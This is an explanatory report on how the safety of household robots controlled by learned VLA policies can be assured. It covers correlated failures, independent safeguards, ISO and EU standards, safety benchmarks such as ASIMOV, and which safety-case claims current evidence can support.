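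Robots that share a policy can also fail together. Ten thousand robots with the same network will tend to make the same mistake whenever they see the same thing, whereas ten thousand human cleaners have different habits, so few of them will make the same mistake in the same week. If a manufacturer starts selling detergent capsules that the policy mistakes for candy, robots all over the country may start putting them in snack bowls. Over many years, the average number of harms may be no higher than if the robots failed independently, but the harms would come in bursts.

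A faulty update would have the same effect. If it causes harm in one in 1,000 tasks and the company installs it on all 10,000 robots overnight, the robots will do 200,000 tasks the next day and harm about 200 people.

### Safeguards outside the policy

The best reply to these arguments is that safety does not have to depend on the policy. A microwave oven shuts off when someone opens the door, whatever program is running. Engineers can likewise restrict a robot with separate devices that work regardless of what the policy outputs.

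Testing the policy and a safeguard separately greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the policy does something hazardous in one of 1,000 tasks, and the safeguard fails to prevent harm in one of 1,000 such cases. The robot then harms somebody once in a million tasks. Bounding that rate directly would take 3 million harm-free trials, but bounding the two component rates takes about 3,000 tests each, and testers can provoke the hazards deliberately to test the safeguard. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the safeguard works just as well when the policy goes wrong. If both use the same camera and steam fogs the lens, both may fail at once. The safeguard also has to cover the hazard in question, which is harder in a home than in a factory.

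Force and speed limits are the simplest safeguard. A controller between the policy and the motors blocks any command above a set limit. Because a moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², halving its speed reduces the energy of a collision to a quarter. Such limits do little about heat, blades or chemicals, since a slow robot can still pour boiling water on a child. The force limit also can't be lower than the job requires. Lifting a five-kilogram pot takes about 50 newtons, and a robot that can lift it can also press someone's hand against the counter with that much force.

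Factories often separate robots from people with fences. Without a fence, the robot needs sensors that detect a person early enough for it to stop. If detecting the person and stopping the arm takes half a second, somebody walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 80 centimeters in that time, so the robot has to start responding before the person is that close. A robot that kept this distance would stop constantly in a narrow kitchen and could never hand anyone a cup. The assumed walking speed may also be wrong for some residents. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) cautions that the figures older standards use for positioning safeguards may not suit elderly people and children.

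An independent stop function cuts power to the motors or brakes them when somebody presses a button or a sensor detects a fault. It reduces risk only if the robot is safe when stopped. A stopped arm may still be pinning somebody's wrist or holding a pan over a flame. A humanoid can fall over when it loses power, as ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* explains. It could land on a child. Some developers also train the model itself to stop. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. This can prevent accidents, but it isn't independent of the AI system. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes such stopping as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

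In a supervised release, a remote operator watches the robot or approves risky steps. This works for dangers that develop slowly, such as a burner left on, but not for fast ones like a cup falling off a counter, which hits the floor in less than half a second. Supervision also weakens as the company assigns more robots to each operator to save money.

Staged exposure means releasing a policy to a few robots first. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) offers one of its VLA models only to selected testers. Suppose the company with the faulty update had installed it on 100 robots instead of 10,000. They would do 2,000 tasks a day, with an 86% chance of causing harm at least once on the first day. The company could then withdraw the update after a few injuries instead of 200. This safeguard is slow to detect rarer harm, because the same 100 robots would need 150 days to complete 300,000 tasks.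 The first customers may also be unusually careful, or have no small children, so later stages can reveal hazards that the early ones didn't.

### What standards and the law ask for

Which standard applies depends on who can get near the robot. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. The ISO 10218 series covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots, which people of any age or ability may use.

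The current edition of ISO 10218, from 2025, has one part on the robot and another on its installation in a workplace. Both follow the usual method of machine safety, in which the manufacturer and the installer identify hazards, reduce the risks and verify that the protective measures work. The MR-1, a fast industrial arm that slows down when people approach, is an example of what certification covers. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an independent testing company had certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, which grades the reliability of safety functions. All of the arm's safety functions reach Performance Level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

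Nobody demonstrates this level by trials alone. By the rule of three, it would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot running continuously. Engineers instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of components, taking into account duplicate channels and built-in fault checks. This works for relays and sensors with known failure rates. A VLA model's dangerous movements don't come from worn-out parts, so the same calculation can't bound how often they happen.

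A new edition of ISO 13482, replacing the 2014 one, has either been published or is close to publication. In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, and the testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

The 2024 draft has clauses on autonomous decisions and actions, collisions, contact with people, stopping, speed and force. For most hazards, it sets out safe design, protective measures, information for users, and verification. A manufacturer that departs from the listed measures has to assess the risk and choose others. The required reliability of a safety function depends on how severe the injury could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. The draft deals mainly with human safety, so it offers little protection against damage to household objects such as dishes.

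These standards organize evidence by hazard, while VLA trials organize it by task. An assessor may need to know what happens when somebody bumps into a robot carrying hot soup, which an 80% success rate at serving soup does not show. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) also reviewed 121 studies and found that research has been slow to adapt to key safety standards.

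Humanoids fit neither standard well, because both developed around robots that stay upright without power. In May 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. ZDNet Korea reports a target date of around May 2028.

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 makes safety requirements binding, and an annex to the draft of ISO 13482 shows which of them the standard aims to cover. Under the text adopted in 2023, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Manufacturers have to assess the risks and document how the machine meets the requirements. If a safety function depends on a machine-learning component with self-evolving behavior, an independent body has to assess it. This could apply to a learned model that stops the robot when a person approaches, but not to a policy that only folds towels. Control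 systems with self-evolving behavior must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which may be difficult to reconcile with marketing a robot for its ability to do tasks that were not specified in advance.

### What safety benchmarks measure

ASIMOV, a series of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, tests whether AI models understand physical danger. For version 2.0, Jindal and colleagues used hospital reports of real injuries and rules from industrial robot safety to generate text, images and videos, and had people label the correct answers. They tested general-purpose models from 2025:

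| Part | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | name the likely injury, and judge whether an action would make it more or less likely | the three largest models named the injury correctly 92% of the time on average; the top score for judging actions was 74% |
| 287 generated videos | recognize the danger and give the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of videos |
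| 164 generated images, each with a rule such as a weight limit | point only to objects that the robot may handle | models broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases |

The models did better at describing danger than at acting on it. An error of 0.75 seconds matters because a person walks more than a meter in that time. The researchers removed cases on which the human raters disagreed, so real situations may be harder to judge. Training on only 200 examples brought one model's rate of rule-breaking below that of all the others, so these scores can improve quickly.

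These tests measure whether a model can identify a knife as dangerous. Because no robot moved in any of them, they don't measure whether an arm controlled by a VLA model keeps the blade away from people.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and tests the reasoning model that gives a VLA model its tasks. According to Parada, it measures how well the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that the benchmark lacks timed faults and sudden disturbances, and that safety tests in general still don't measure the full delay between a danger and a real robot's response. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at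 a particular site.

Some newer benchmarks use physical robots. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. The tasks test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, repairs unsafe plans, reacts to hazards during a task, resists malicious instructions and remembers earlier warnings. A model that completes each of the 13 physical tasks once without harm would still have an upper bound of 21% on its harm rate for such tasks. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), six language models controlling a two-armed robot received four unsafe instructions, and four of the models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. Refusal tests are useful against misuse, but they don't cover most household accidents, which begin with a harmless request.

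Both studies focus on general-purpose models, and there is less evidence about the movements of VLA models. According to *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), one simulated safety test of low-level robot behavior, SafeLIBERO, covers only one risk, and another, VLA-Arena, has very few safety tasks.

### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It is only as strong as its weakest necessary claim, so companies can make it easier to defend by narrowing the use. For example, a robot might fold towels in a locked room, with a switch that cuts its power when somebody opens the door. If the robot can't fall or start a fire, the safety case depends mostly on the lock and the switch, which an assessor can test in an afternoon, and it would hold even if the policy failed to fold half the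 towels.

In a family's living room, much more depends on the policy. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read broadly, this restriction could exclude household tasks such as carrying hot soup past a toddler.

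| Claim | Could present evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| The arm stays below its speed and force limits whatever the policy outputs. | Yes, with tests and certification of the separate controller. |
| Nobody can reach the robot while it is moving. | Yes, in a workplace with barriers and door switches. |
| In homes like the 30 that Figure rented, Helix 2.5 fails at roughly half of its attempts at three chores. | Yes, and this helps a company plan how many people it needs for supervision. |
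| The developer looked for specific unsafe behaviors and corrected those it found. | Yes, if it kept records and repeated the tests on the corrected version. |
| The policy stops in time when a person approaches. | No. The evidence consists of benchmark scores and demonstrations, without a failure rate for the whole robot. |
| The robot harms somebody in fewer than one of 100,000 household tasks. | No. The home trials number in the hundreds, and their published results don't count injuries. |
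| The robot is safe around small children without an adult in the room. | No. The home trials did not measure this. |
| The next version will be at least as safe. | No, not before the developer has tested it. |
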